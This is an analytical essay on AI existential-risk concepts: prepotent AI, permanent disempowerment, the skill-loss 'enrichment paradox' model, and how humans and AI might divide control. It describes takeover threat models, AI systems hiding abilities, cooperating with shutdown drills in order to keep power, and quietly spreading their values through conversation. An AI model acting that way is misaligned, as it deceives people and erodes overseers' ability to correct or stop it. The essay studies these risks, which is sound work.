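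Slowing development would cost far more than preparing to slow it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that puts safety research first and then resumes development. In one scenario, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and the probability of an irreversible loss of control is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. This trade-off looks favorable because of the 75% figure, which comes from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If the risk at full speed were 1%, a similar delay could reduce it by at most one percentage point, and customers would still bear a similar loss.

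Barnett calls the cost of his own measures "relatively small". This is most plausible for reporting rules and whistleblower protections, which Bullock (2026) also recommends as steps that would hardly slow innovation. Bullock concedes that a libertarian might object even to these, fearing that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Barnett's hardware measures demand more. He suggests that governments require always-on location tracking in new AI chips and limit direct sales to small buyers, who would have to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. If the threshold is thirty years away, those buyers would face these restrictions for decades, and the rules might not suit the hardware in use by then.

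## Prepotent AI

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain the development of AI. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) address a different worry, that nobody could undo the effects of an AI system that is already running. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse.

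Critch and Krueger wanted a concept that did not depend on superintelligence. Bostrom had argued that a superintelligent AI would probably be unstoppable, but his arguments seemed to them to assume that the AI acts roughly like a rational agent. They thought an AI could threaten human survival without being a rational agent and without beating people at nearly everything. So they looked for smaller sets of abilities that might be enough, which they call "minimum viable existential risks".

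### What the definition requires

The AI's effects on the world must be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A computer worm that nobody could eradicate would not qualify if it only slowed down some machines. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy uses the term "transformative AI" for roughly this condition on its own.

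There is no unit for measuring such effects, so some cases are hard to judge. Suppose an AI ran a worldwide police state that nobody could overthrow, but farms, cities and forests stayed as they are today. Human life would have changed enormously. Critch and Krueger write of transforming humanity's "habitat", so whether this AI counts as prepotent depends on whether a habitat includes laws and governments.

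Any group of humans alive at the time must also be unable to stop or reverse the change, even if all its members suddenly agreed to try. An AI therefore isn't prepotent if political disagreement is the only thing preventing people from stopping it. For example, suppose a network of automated factories is spreading across the continents. Every government wants to shut it down, but they can't agree on who should pay. The network isn't prepotent, because they could stop it if they agreed. It would be prepotent if all the world's armies and engineers tried together to cut its power and it repaired itself faster than they could damage it.

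An AI can be prepotent even if people can change the form of its impact, as long as they cannot stop it. The network would still be prepotent if people could get it to build in deserts instead of on farmland but could not get it to stop building. People could therefore keep a good deal of influence over a prepotent AI.

Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean one or more automated decision-making units, which may cooperate or compete and need not share a goal or owner. In one of their examples, a group deploys a powerful system for managing machine learning online, but the system lacks a key cognitive ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm, which the system finds and uses to gain that ability. The system becomes prepotent as a result, although neither group built a prepotent system.

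Critch and Krueger count any AI as prepotent if its deployment makes human survival impossible, even if the AI doesn't survive either. The concept therefore covers Sotala's attacker, which wipes out humanity and also perishes. It also covers multipolar cases that decisive strategic advantage leaves out.

### Abilities that might be enough

One such ability is technological autonomy, which an AI would have if it could outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research and engineering. It might then build a prepotent AI, or expand its own activities until people could contend with them no better than wild animals can with human industry.

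Replication speed could also make an AI prepotent, because the AI might copy itself and use up the Earth's resources before people could intervene. Critch and Krueger compare this to a virus that kills a large animal by taking its cells apart to make more copies of itself. The virus only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system, and it can do so without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense. An AI that was very good at spreading and at resisting removal could be unstoppable in the same way, even if it were very bad at most of what people do.

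The comparison shows that general intelligence isn't necessary, but it makes replication look easier than it would be for AI. A virus copies itself using machinery in the animal's cells. AI software can copy itself onto existing computers, but people could switch the computers off if they all agreed to. To grow beyond those computers, it would need chip factories and power stations.

A fast-growing system can become prepotent while people argue about it. If the number of automated factories doubles every month and governments need six months to agree on a response, there will be 64 times as many factories when they act. By then, the network may have become unstoppable even though nobody changed its design.

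The last ability is social acumen, which an AI might use to persuade whole nations to give up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger's example is the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one person's influential use of language during a time of unrest. The example shows how much harm persuasion can do, but it fits their definition poorly. Persuasion works by changing what people want, while the unanimity condition concerns what would happen if everybody wanted to stop, and the Holocaust would have ended if everyone involved had agreed to end it.

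A persuasive AI would become prepotent only after people had given it so many weapons, factories and power stations that they couldn't take them back even if they changed their minds. Kokotajlo's persuasion tools, which ruin public debate but control nothing else, could take a group past its point of no return without being prepotent.

### From transformative to unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI "misaligned" if its deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. This is narrower than the usual meaning, that an AI fails to act according to somebody's values. They also call such an AI "unsurvivable", which is clearer.

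All unsurvivable AI is prepotent, and all prepotent AI is transformative. A system can become more dangerous after its release, so these thresholds may come years apart, but they always come in the same order:

T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(unsurvivable)

Suppose the factory network starts to transform the world's industry in 2035. A huge change to the Earth is then certain, but governments could still halt or reverse it. In 2041 the network becomes prepotent. People can no longer stop it, though they may still influence where it builds and what it emits. By 2050 its emissions have started a process that will make the air unbreathable, and no one can prevent human extinction. People might live for decades after that, but Ord would date the catastrophe to 2050 at the latest, as he dates an asteroid catastrophe to the last day when action could have helped.

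These dates depend on people as well as on the AI. Critch and Krueger describe how a war could destroy so many resources, or so much of people's ability to cooperate, that a system they could previously have survived becomes fatal even though the system itself hasn't changed.

It would be difficult to tell when an AI had become prepotent, because the definition concerns what would happen if everyone tried to stop it, and nobody can check this directly without trying. Critch and Krueger call for a rigorous theory of how to recognise prepotence, and they warn that an AI may hide its abilities. Abilities could also stay hidden without any intention to deceive, because developers who reject every system that looks dangerous may keep the ones whose dangerous abilities don't show.

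### Would an unstoppable AI be fatal?

Even if nobody could stop an AI, it would take a further argument to show that everyone would die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes human extinction from civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment.

Critch and Krueger support this step with what they call the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and narrow ranges of temperature, air pressure and radiation, while machines can already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. A prepotent AI would change the Earth on a global scale, and changes that were harmless at first could build up until one of these conditions failed. Any particular failure is unlikely, but there are many possible failures, so the chance of at least one can be high. If there were ten conditions, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, that chance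 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Critch and Krueger conclude that a prepotent AI would probably be fatal if nobody tried to make it safe. They compare such an AI to a planet picked at random, which would almost certainly kill anyone who tried to live there.

But people wouldn't choose an AI at random. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recounts an example from Garfinkel, a critic of a related argument about the goals an AI would have. An aeroplane's windows could be open or closed in many combinations, and only one has every window closed. Engineers deliberately choose that combination because it is safe, so its rarity among the possibilities doesn't make it unlikely. AI developers also want their customers to survive. If their efforts cut the chance of each failure in the earlier example from 10% to 1%, the total risk would fall from 65% to a little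 under 10%.

Humanity's own record also counts against the comparison with a random planet. Humanity has already changed the Earth as much as the definition of prepotent AI requires, and there are far more people now than before farming began, so a change of that size is not fatal in itself. But people had reason to keep the planet habitable and could correct some of their mistakes. Critch and Krueger note that countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. A prepotent AI that caused similar damage might not need the ozone layer, and people could not make it stop.

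The aeroplane example is weakest on correcting mistakes, because engineers who find an open window can close it before the next flight, but nobody can take a prepotent AI out of use to fix it. Developers could still learn from weaker systems first. How much this helps depends on whether the weaker systems have the same faults, and on whether developers notice when a system becomes prepotent. If they don't notice, they will have designed its safety measures for a less powerful system.

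Critch and Krueger accept that the risk depends on how much effort people make, but leave open how much would be enough. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly connected systems should be expected to fail catastrophically, but they also cite research on organisations that have run hazardous systems, such as air traffic control, for decades without incident. The argument gives no reason to favour either comparison, so it can't show that the AI that companies actually build would probably be fatal.

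The danger is easier to see if the changes aren't random. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that a superintelligence might level cities and cover the planet with datacentres to get more computing power, or capture all the Sun's light for energy. People would die because the AI would take the land and sunlight they need. But this explanation assumes that the AI pursues goals over the long term, an assumption Critch and Krueger were trying to avoid.

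In their own example of a machine economy, autonomous corporations take over finance and manufacturing, then mining, oil drilling and forestry, until they can supply each other and grow without human workers or customers. They pollute because none of them needs clean air, and people have nothing left to offer them in exchange for stopping. The example doesn't depend on random change or on a single AI with a plan. It is a more convincing route to extinction than an arbitrary transformation because it explains why the damage would continue in the same direction.

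Critch and Krueger say that the loss of this bargaining power could make the machine economy prepotent. To be prepotent, the economy would also have to withstand force, because people might still be able to destroy it after it stopped needing their labour.

### Cases that test the definition

Suppose several companies are racing to automate the world's industry. Their systems are slowly poisoning the atmosphere, and everyone knows it. Each company keeps going because it expects the others to. If they all agreed, they could switch the systems off in an afternoon, but they never agree, and everyone dies.

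No AI in this story is prepotent. Critch and Krueger's closest category is "extinctive" AI, which leads to extinction even though humanity could have prevented that outcome at every point. But they count extinctive AI as a kind of prepotent AI, so people can't stop its impact on the Earth and could at most keep it from killing them. The race doesn't fit this category because people could stop it altogether. Critch and Krueger say that extinctive AI may be very important but don't focus on it, partly because they suspect that prepotent systems are unsurvivable by default. That reason doesn't apply to the race, which leads to extinction without prepotent AI. Coordination failures like this play a much larger role in Critch's later scenarios with many competing AI systems.

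The web page for Critch and Krueger's report describes prepotent AI more loosely, as "impossible or very difficult" to turn off through coordinated human efforts. The race might qualify under this wording, because getting rivals to cooperate can be very difficult. But the term would then cover both machines that nobody can stop and machines that people merely fail to stop, and better diplomacy could prevent a disaster only in the second case.

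The stricter version also helps answer an objection in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Some people argue that AI is dangerous because more competent groups tend to gain power over less competent ones, but the same reasoning seems to make corporations an existential risk. Corporations still depend on people, so one would stop if its employees, its customers and everyone else agreed to shut it down. A prepotent machine economy would continue even if everyone agreed to shut it down.

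In another case, an AI runs the world and nobody can remove it. People live long, comfortable lives but have no say in anything important. The AI is prepotent, but it isn't misaligned in Critch and Krueger's sense because people survive. Critch and Krueger deliberately exclude bad futures without extinction, since readers disagree about which ones are bad enough to count. This makes "misaligned" easier to apply, but it also means that an AI can permanently disempower humanity without counting as misaligned.

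A benevolent AI that prevented wars and cured diseases would also be prepotent if people had no choice about keeping it, even if they would have chosen to. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post from October 2020, quotes Critch's remark that an AI could be imagined "looking after you, but not letting you control it". Critch still advised against building prepotent AI because people who don't control the "knobs" risk having them set wrong.

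A benevolent system could also become dangerous later. Its goals might change, or a war might leave people more vulnerable than the system was designed to allow for, and people could do little about either. This risk of catastrophe is a good reason to avoid such a system. But if the AI looked after people well for as long as they existed, it would be strange to say that a catastrophe had happened when it became prepotent.

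### Can people avoid building it?

Critch and Krueger think that making prepotent AI safe would be "an unnecessary risk from many perspectives", and ask why people shouldn't build beneficial AI that isn't prepotent. But somebody else may build prepotent AI, and a ban would have to hold everywhere and permanently to prevent this. An institution strong enough to guarantee such a ban might itself be a power that nobody could stop, which is what the ban was meant to prevent.

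This objection doesn't account for the difference between a strong institution and an unstoppable machine. If inspectors, judges and soldiers enforced the ban, humanity could agree to end it. Critch and Krueger discuss "existential safety systems" in which people and automated tools work together to protect the public. Such a system need not be prepotent to watch for dangerous manufacturing capabilities and warn governments about them, or to issue shutdown commands to other AI systems.

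The objection is more serious if a ban has to last for centuries. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred years. An automated enforcer that nobody could switch off might be more reliable, and someone who expects human institutions to fail may prefer it. Critch and Krueger also acknowledge that governments may never agree on who should control a safety system, and that whoever controls it could misuse it.

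A prepotent AI has its own reliability problem. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence, said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that safety would require a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake. A permanent ban would need to be similarly reliable. But people can't stop a prepotent AI that fails, while they may be able to repair a failed ban if they find the illegal project before its AI becomes prepotent.

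Another objection is that useful AI may not stay below the threshold. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* asks whether a superintelligence that isn't prepotent makes sense. If a superintelligence could defeat any restraint people devised, avoiding prepotence would mean giving up superintelligence and its possible benefits. Yampolskiy accepts that loss, but people who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases, and who think researchers can make it safe, may not.

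On a more optimistic view, published in Noema magazine, a superintelligent AI would face many physical limits before it could "go rogue". These limits would give researchers several natural checkpoints at which to reduce the risk. An AI that still needed people to build its chips, for example, would be easier to contain. This makes avoiding prepotence look more feasible, but companies in a race may neither recognise a checkpoint nor be willing to stop at it.

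### Use of the term since 2020

Critch explained prepotence on a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2020, and readers discussed it on blogs and forums, but the term has not come into wide use. There were already many other terms for advanced AI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, covers 101 definitions of 69 such terms. *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk*, an introduction for scientists and politicians, makes a similar case using the term "uncontrollable AI", which needs less explanation.

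Burden reports that researchers moved from "superintelligence" towards concepts such as transformative AI, which focus on what AI does to the world instead of how intelligent it is. Critch and Krueger wanted the same change of focus. But "transformative AI" leaves out their unanimity condition, so it covers both AI that people could switch off and AI that they could never stop.

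## Permanent disempowerment

Permanent disempowerment is an outcome in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and has no realistic way to regain it, whether or not anyone survives. It differs from prepotence, which concerns whether people could stop an AI.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) makes a well-known argument for AI risk that ends in permanent disempowerment. It considers whether, by 2070, developers will have strong incentives to build AI systems that plan ahead and understand how power works. Developers may find it much harder to make such systems safe than to make systems that merely look attractive to use. Some of these systems would then seek power in ways nobody intended. The last two of the six premises are that this ends in "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" and that the result is an existential catastrophe.

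Carlsmith adds up the power that AI systems gain, so his argument doesn't require a single AI to dominate. He compares people's position to that of chimpanzees. No person or institution rules the world, yet humans have far more power than chimpanzees. Similarly, rival AI systems could disempower people even if none had a decisive strategic advantage.

People might also end up sharing power with AI. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that people could destroy them all only by an extreme step such as shutting down the internet. If people made a deal with the system instead, they would keep some power. He doubts that such a deal would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would have reason to keep increasing its share of power.

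The argument covers only disempowerment that people didn't intend. It leaves out cases where people choose to share power with AI, which Carlsmith thinks may eventually be right if they fully understand what they are doing. It also leaves out a dictator who rules through obedient AI, because that AI does what its owner wants.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the step from wanting power to taking it regardless of the harm to others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires AI systems that care so little about people that they would permanently disempower humanity to gain power. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't establish this. Some of his evidence is weak. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone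 tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but it might still act differently during a long task in which it had real power. The objection also doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over power whether or not the AI wants it.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three meanings of disempowerment. One is domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. For example, an AI that controls a city's water might force engineers to build it more data centres. Power over others isn't always domination. A good basketball coach decides how the players train, but with their consent and for their benefit.

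Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, even if nobody gives them orders. For example, AI-run companies might buy so much farmland for solar panels that families can't afford food.

Disenfranchisement means that humans lose influence over the direction of civilisation. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses "permanent disempowerment" for a similar future, in which people survive and live well but get only a tiny part of the resources in space. Bales leaves open whether the Milky Way example counts as disempowerment. The people in it could still change their laws and replace their leaders, so anyone who says they have lost influence has to specify what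 they can no longer influence.

Bales defines disenfranchisement as a loss of influence by humans in general. Under this definition, humans would not be disenfranchised if one dictator truly commanded the AI systems, even if everyone else had no say.

Some researchers use "disempowerment" for something on a much smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies "situational disempowerment" among AI users, which can involve a distorted view of reality or value judgements that aren't really the user's own. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to end a marriage may regret it, but can stop using the chatbot. The study treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and more structural.

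### How AI could gain power without people losing it

Bales argues that assuming people must lose whatever power AI gains confuses two kinds of power. If an AI dominates someone, that person is disempowered by definition. But power can also mean the ability to do things, which one party can gain without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while patients gain years of healthy life. The usual argument that AI will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, concerns this second kind, so it doesn't by itself show that people would lose out.

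AI systems might control people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this requires a "Goldilocks zone", in which AI is strong enough to control people but still needs their work or is vulnerable to their resistance. Force would also have to work better than trade, since an AI could pay people for their labour. Bales adds that the disempowerment might be temporary, because an AI might leave people alone once it had passed through this zone.

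AI systems might also take resources that people need, even if people were neither useful nor threatening to them. This is most likely if the systems have goals that they can always pursue further. An AI that tries to make as much money as possible, forever, could use any amount of land and energy, while one that only has to advise on a single share purchase in the next minute needs very little. Bales thinks the case for expecting such open-ended goals is speculative, so he regards the likelihood of radical disempowerment as unsettled. He also allows that many systems with modest needs could together deprive people of resources.

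### When a loss is permanent

Any of these losses could be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently losing every realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control is enough. To have meaningful influence, people must be able in practice to shape important aims, challenge decisions and change the arrangements, but they don't have to supervise every decision.

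Two societies can look the same today but differ in whether humans could regain control. In both, AI might decide every court case while human judges have no influence. One society still trains lawyers and could return the courts to them within a few years. In the other, AI also controls the police and closes any school that teaches law, so humans might never be able to take back the courts.

In the second society, AI actively prevents people from regaining influence. Carlsmith contrasts this danger with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI that wants to keep its power would resist each attempt to take that power away. But even if AI didn't resist, people could be unable to regain influence because they had forgotten how to manage without it.

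### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this kind of forgetting. They track human capability H and delegation D, the share of tasks that people leave to AI. Both run from 0 to 1. If everyone faces the same average level of delegation, the equations are:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

The first equation describes skill. People learn at a rate that depends on α, but only from tasks they still do themselves. They learn slowly when they have little skill to build on and when they are close to mastery. Delegation makes them forget at a rate that depends on β. The small number ε lets them relearn from nothing, for instance through schooling. The second equation describes delegation, which rises when the AI's capability K exceeds people's own and when other people delegate. The parameters γ and δ set the strength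 of these effects.

Park and colleagues base the model on three fairly uncontroversial assumptions: learning requires existing skill, learning requires practice, and disuse causes forgetting. The second equation makes the stronger assumption that people lack foresight, so nobody in the model keeps practising to avoid becoming dependent.

As long as K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or lose all their skill and delegate everything. Their starting point determines which outcome they reach.

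Park and colleagues also simulated a population of 100 people with random variation. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. It fell most steeply at about K = 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. Their "paradox" is that a better AI can leave people far less capable.

The equations without randomness don't have this threshold. In them, people who start with 95% capability and delegate 2% of their tasks keep their skill for any K below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to random fluctuations, which push people towards dependence. The starting point probably matters too, because the simulated people began with a capability of about 0.80, so an AI at 0.85 was already better than most of them.

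The data behind the model mainly concern how fast people forget. Park and colleagues estimated β separately for four cases:

| Case | Observed decline | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 17% lower scores on unassisted exams | 4 sessions |
| Doctors using AI in colonoscopies | 21% lower detection rate without AI | 12 weeks |
| People using GPS | About 30% decline in spatial memory, inferred from a correlation | 3 years |
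| Airline pilots using autopilot | 38% failed basic awareness tasks | About 20 years |

Each estimate of β reproduces a single number, so these cases can't test the rest of the model. Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit was close (R² = 0.946, with three parameters), but many other things changed in those years, and the average score across OECD countries fell by less than 6%. Nobody has observed the collapse, and Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

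Their claim about recovery is even weaker. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. One of their calculations gives about 2,000 time units to get from no capability to half, while another gives about 78 units for recovery. Solving the first equation with no delegation, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 gives about 92 units from zero, or 78 from a capability of 0.01. They appear to have reached 2,000 by ignoring that learning speeds up as skill returns. If β is also 0.05, capability takes about 78 units to fall from half to 0.01 under total delegation, so recovery takes no longer than the decline. If a unit is a month, 78 units is six and a half years.

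The model is more convincing about why people might never begin to recover. As long as the AI is available and better than they are, delegation keeps rising under the second equation. People would have to give up a useful tool for years to regain a skill they don't yet need. Compulsory practice helps only partly. In the simulations at K = 0.90, doing one task in five without AI raised capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still had less than a third of full skill.

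People can also lose a skill without losing influence. Most people who rely on calculators, for example, have not lost any say over their government. A society can stay in charge of its AI if enough people can check it, overrule it and replace it. The model is relevant to disempowerment only if the skills needed to do those things disappear.

### Hard cases

If AI systems took over every government in 2040, but a fault disabled them in 2090 and people regained control, the disempowerment would not be permanent, even though many people would have lived and died without any say in their future. People may still have passed a point of no return and been saved by luck. The takeover could also cause a permanent loss. If the AI systems had already sent machines to settle the rest of the galaxy, people would have regained little beyond the Earth.

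If an AI government held a working referendum every ten years on returning power to people, but voters always chose to keep the AI, they would not be permanently disempowered. They would have a realistic way to regain power, even if they would almost certainly never use it. Carlsmith raises a similar problem for definitions of existential catastrophe, noting that jumping out of a window is "open" to him even though he won't do it. Whether a case meets a definition can therefore depend on whether the definition is based on what people could do or what they will probably do.

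The conclusion changes if the AI also controls schools and news so that nobody ever hears the case for human government. The voters can still vote it out, but it has made sure they won't want to. Bales doesn't count this shaping of preferences as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. By that standard, these voters have lost control because the AI chooses their goals.

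People might also knowingly and irreversibly hand over power. Their grandchildren would have no influence and no way to get it, so they would meet both conditions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Carlsmith's argument wouldn't cover them because the original handover was intentional, even though the grandchildren had no say in it.

People can also keep legal authority over an AI system after losing real influence over it. A parliament might keep the right to shut down the AI that runs the electricity grid after the last engineers who could run the grid without it have retired. A shutdown would cut power to hospitals, so no government would dare to order one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes organisations that have the authority and physical access to switch a system off but no workable alternative to it.

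This parliament has lost influence over the grid, but perhaps not permanently. It might be able to train engineers and build a backup system within ten years. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests how it could lose that option too. Institutions come to see human judgement as slow and expensive, so they delegate more, and people lose the ability to challenge the decisions. If no parliament would ever pay for the training, regaining influence is hardly realistic, even though the engineering is possible.

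### Recognising a permanent loss

People living under AI rule couldn't observe that it would last forever. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against inferring permanence from a failure to recover by some date, and a calculation supports this. Suppose people start out 50% confident that they have no chance of regaining control, and otherwise think they have a 1% chance each year. Fifty years of failure would be certain if they had no chance, and about 61% likely if they had a 1% chance each year. After those fifty years, they should be only about 62% confident that they have no chance.

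Whether disempowerment is permanent depends on whether the yearly chance of recovery shrinks. If it stays at 1%, people have less than a 1% chance of still being powerless after 500 years. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, they have about a 2% chance of ever recovering. Anyone who calls a loss permanent should explain why recovery keeps getting harder. The AI might be growing stronger, for example, or the last people who remember how to run things might be dying. A forecaster who can't explain this can still predict something checkable, such as whether people will regain control within a century.

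Dependence is easier to test for before the loss is complete. A hospital can switch off its AI for a day and see whether the staff can cope. Such drills would also give people practice. In simulations by Park and colleagues, cutting off the AI in a quarter of time steps raised capability at K = 0.90 from 0.13 to 0.35. But a drill can't show whether an AI would resist a real shutdown, because an AI that wanted to keep its power would have good reason to cooperate with a shutdown it expected to last only a day.

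## Graded shares of control

People are permanently disempowered only if they lose "meaningful" influence, so anyone who uses the concept has to decide how much influence is meaningful. Forecasters could instead ask how much control people keep. They could then describe a future in which people hold 30% of the control and AI systems hold 70%, without deciding whether those people are disempowered.

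*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of this kind, from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where they have strong, effective influence. A single number leaves out how that influence is divided among people and which decisions they can still challenge. A score of 0.3 could describe a world where everyone has a modest say, or one where a few hundred executives have a large say and nobody else has any.

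### Resources, decisions and the long run

A share of control can be a share of resources, such as wealth, land and energy. It can also be the share of important decisions that people make themselves, or their share of influence over the long run, which is how much the distant future would change if people wanted something different.

Suppose that in 2060 people own 80% of the world's wealth but make only 5% of the important decisions, because AI systems run their companies and advise their governments. The AI systems mostly follow their owners' wishes about what to build and preserve, but they also have some aims of their own, and about half of what the world looks like in 2500 depends on what people wanted. People's share of control then depends on whether it is measured by resources, decisions or long-run influence.

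If the AI systems quietly stopped following people's wishes about the distant future, the last figure could fall to almost zero while the other two stayed the same. Few people would notice, because although a statistical office can count who owns what, nobody can observe how the year 2500 would have turned out if people had wanted something else.

A group that holds a large share of resources can also risk losing them if it has only a small share of control over decisions. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers minds that run on computers, may deserve moral consideration, and could multiply until they vastly outnumbered people. If each of these digital minds had a vote, they would control welfare payments and the system of property rights. People who owned 80% of the wealth would then keep it only as long as the digital minds allowed.

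### Part of the future without ruling any of it

Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, considers an AI that has unusual values but can't conquer the world. Grace points out that people's tastes change all the time, so the AI might do better to promote its values openly than to wait for Bostrom's treacherous turn.

In Grace's example, an entity wants the world to contain more red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could put them on a flag for a cause likely to spread, design an emoji, or popularise a slang word. An AI that talks to billions of people every day could also take its values for granted in conversation, or hint that elites share them.

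Grace suggests that taking over 1% of the world might give an AI about 1% of the future in expectation. If so, an AI with a 1 in 1,000 chance of conquering everything would do ten times better by securing 1% peacefully. AI systems that chose this strategy would be easier to notice than systems that lay in wait. But people might lose much of what they value long before any AI was strong enough to take over.

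The 1% estimate depends on what happens to small shares over time. Grace acknowledges that whoever holds 1% may eventually lose it all but could also end up with everything, and is unsure whether the chance of ending up with everything is above or below 1%. It would be 1% if the competition worked like a fair lottery in which each holder had tickets in proportion to its share. If large holders tend to grow at the expense of small ones, the chance would be much lower, and the AI would have more reason to gamble on a takeover.

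The harm also depends on what the AI wants. Hardly anyone would mind a few more red stripes, but a reader of *Partial value takeover without world takeover* replied that an AI might want people to spend all their time making stripes, and that the danger depends on how "grabby" its values are. Grace also limits the claim to fairly superficial values, such as what people want because of their circumstances. An AI that changed everyone's taste in logos might leave their deeper values alone.

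Other writers consider divisions that both sides might welcome. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* compares giving all resources to people, giving all of them to digital minds that gain far more well-being from the same resources, and giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to people. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would find the split about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. An ordinary person might find it more than 90% as good as people keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically richer.

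Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a similar example. People with conventional tastes build their ideal society in the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, take all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups get almost everything they want, even if one started with much less power.

### What keeps a 70/30 division stable

Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* begins with a simple model in which whoever controls today's resources also controls what those resources produce. If everyone reinvests everything, the total grows but the shares stay fixed. A split of 70% for AI and 30% for people could then last a very long time.

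Christiano thinks this model fits the present poorly, because the most important resources are people, and no generation has much control over the next. That is why the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. Machines, unlike people, can belong to whoever makes them. The division of resources soon after human-level AI arrives might therefore last much longer than earlier divisions of wealth did.

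The shares shift over time if one side saves less than the other. Suppose people spend much of their income on comfortable lives, so their wealth grows by 3% a year, while AI systems reinvest more and grow theirs by 5%. If people start with a 30% share, it falls to 10% in about 70 years and to 1% in about 195. They may not feel poorer, because their wealth grows about eightfold in the first 70 years.

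Growth can also favour whichever side is larger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies that can turn their output into more labour by building AI systems and robots, so that bigger economies grow faster. In its simplified model, output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Suppose an AI-owned economy starts at 70, a human-owned one starts at 30, and they don't trade or share technology. By the time the AI economy reaches 700, the human one has reached only 49, or about 6.5% of the total. When the AI economy reaches 7,000, the human one is at 52, which is less than 1%. Physical limits would eventually stop this kind of growth, but by then people might have hardly any share left.

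Copying could prevent this. Countries that are behind often catch up by adopting technology that the leader had to invent, and Forethought finds this objection fairly convincing. People with 30% of the economy could do the same if AI-run companies sold them new machines or they could take the machines apart. Copying would help them less if they couldn't understand the technology or run it without AI.

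A division of control can also break down if the parties fight over it. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studied rivals who can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Such an arrangement lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive.

Whether a division of control lasts can depend on the returns to fighting. Suppose people start with 30% and AIs with 70%, and the two sides repeatedly fight over everything. Each round raises the ratio between their shares to the power m, which represents the returns to fighting. If m is 2, a small advantage counts for a lot, and people's share falls to 16%, then 3%, then 0.1%. If m is 0.5, an advantage counts for less, and people's share rises to 40%, then 45%, and approaches half. The division stays at 70/30 only if m is 1.

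Papazyan (2026) models competition in which power raises the chance of winning conflicts over resources. In the model, when there are many competitors and nothing restrains the competition, power and resources usually end up with a few of them. The result leaves open whether those few would be people or AI systems.

People and AI might both prefer a stable division of control to a war and still fail to maintain that division. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the two sides are especially likely to misjudge each other's strength and to have trouble making binding promises. Suppose people hold 30% of control today but expect a stronger AI to cut their share to 5% in ten years. If fighting now would leave them with 15% on average, people who care mostly about the long run would do better to fight.

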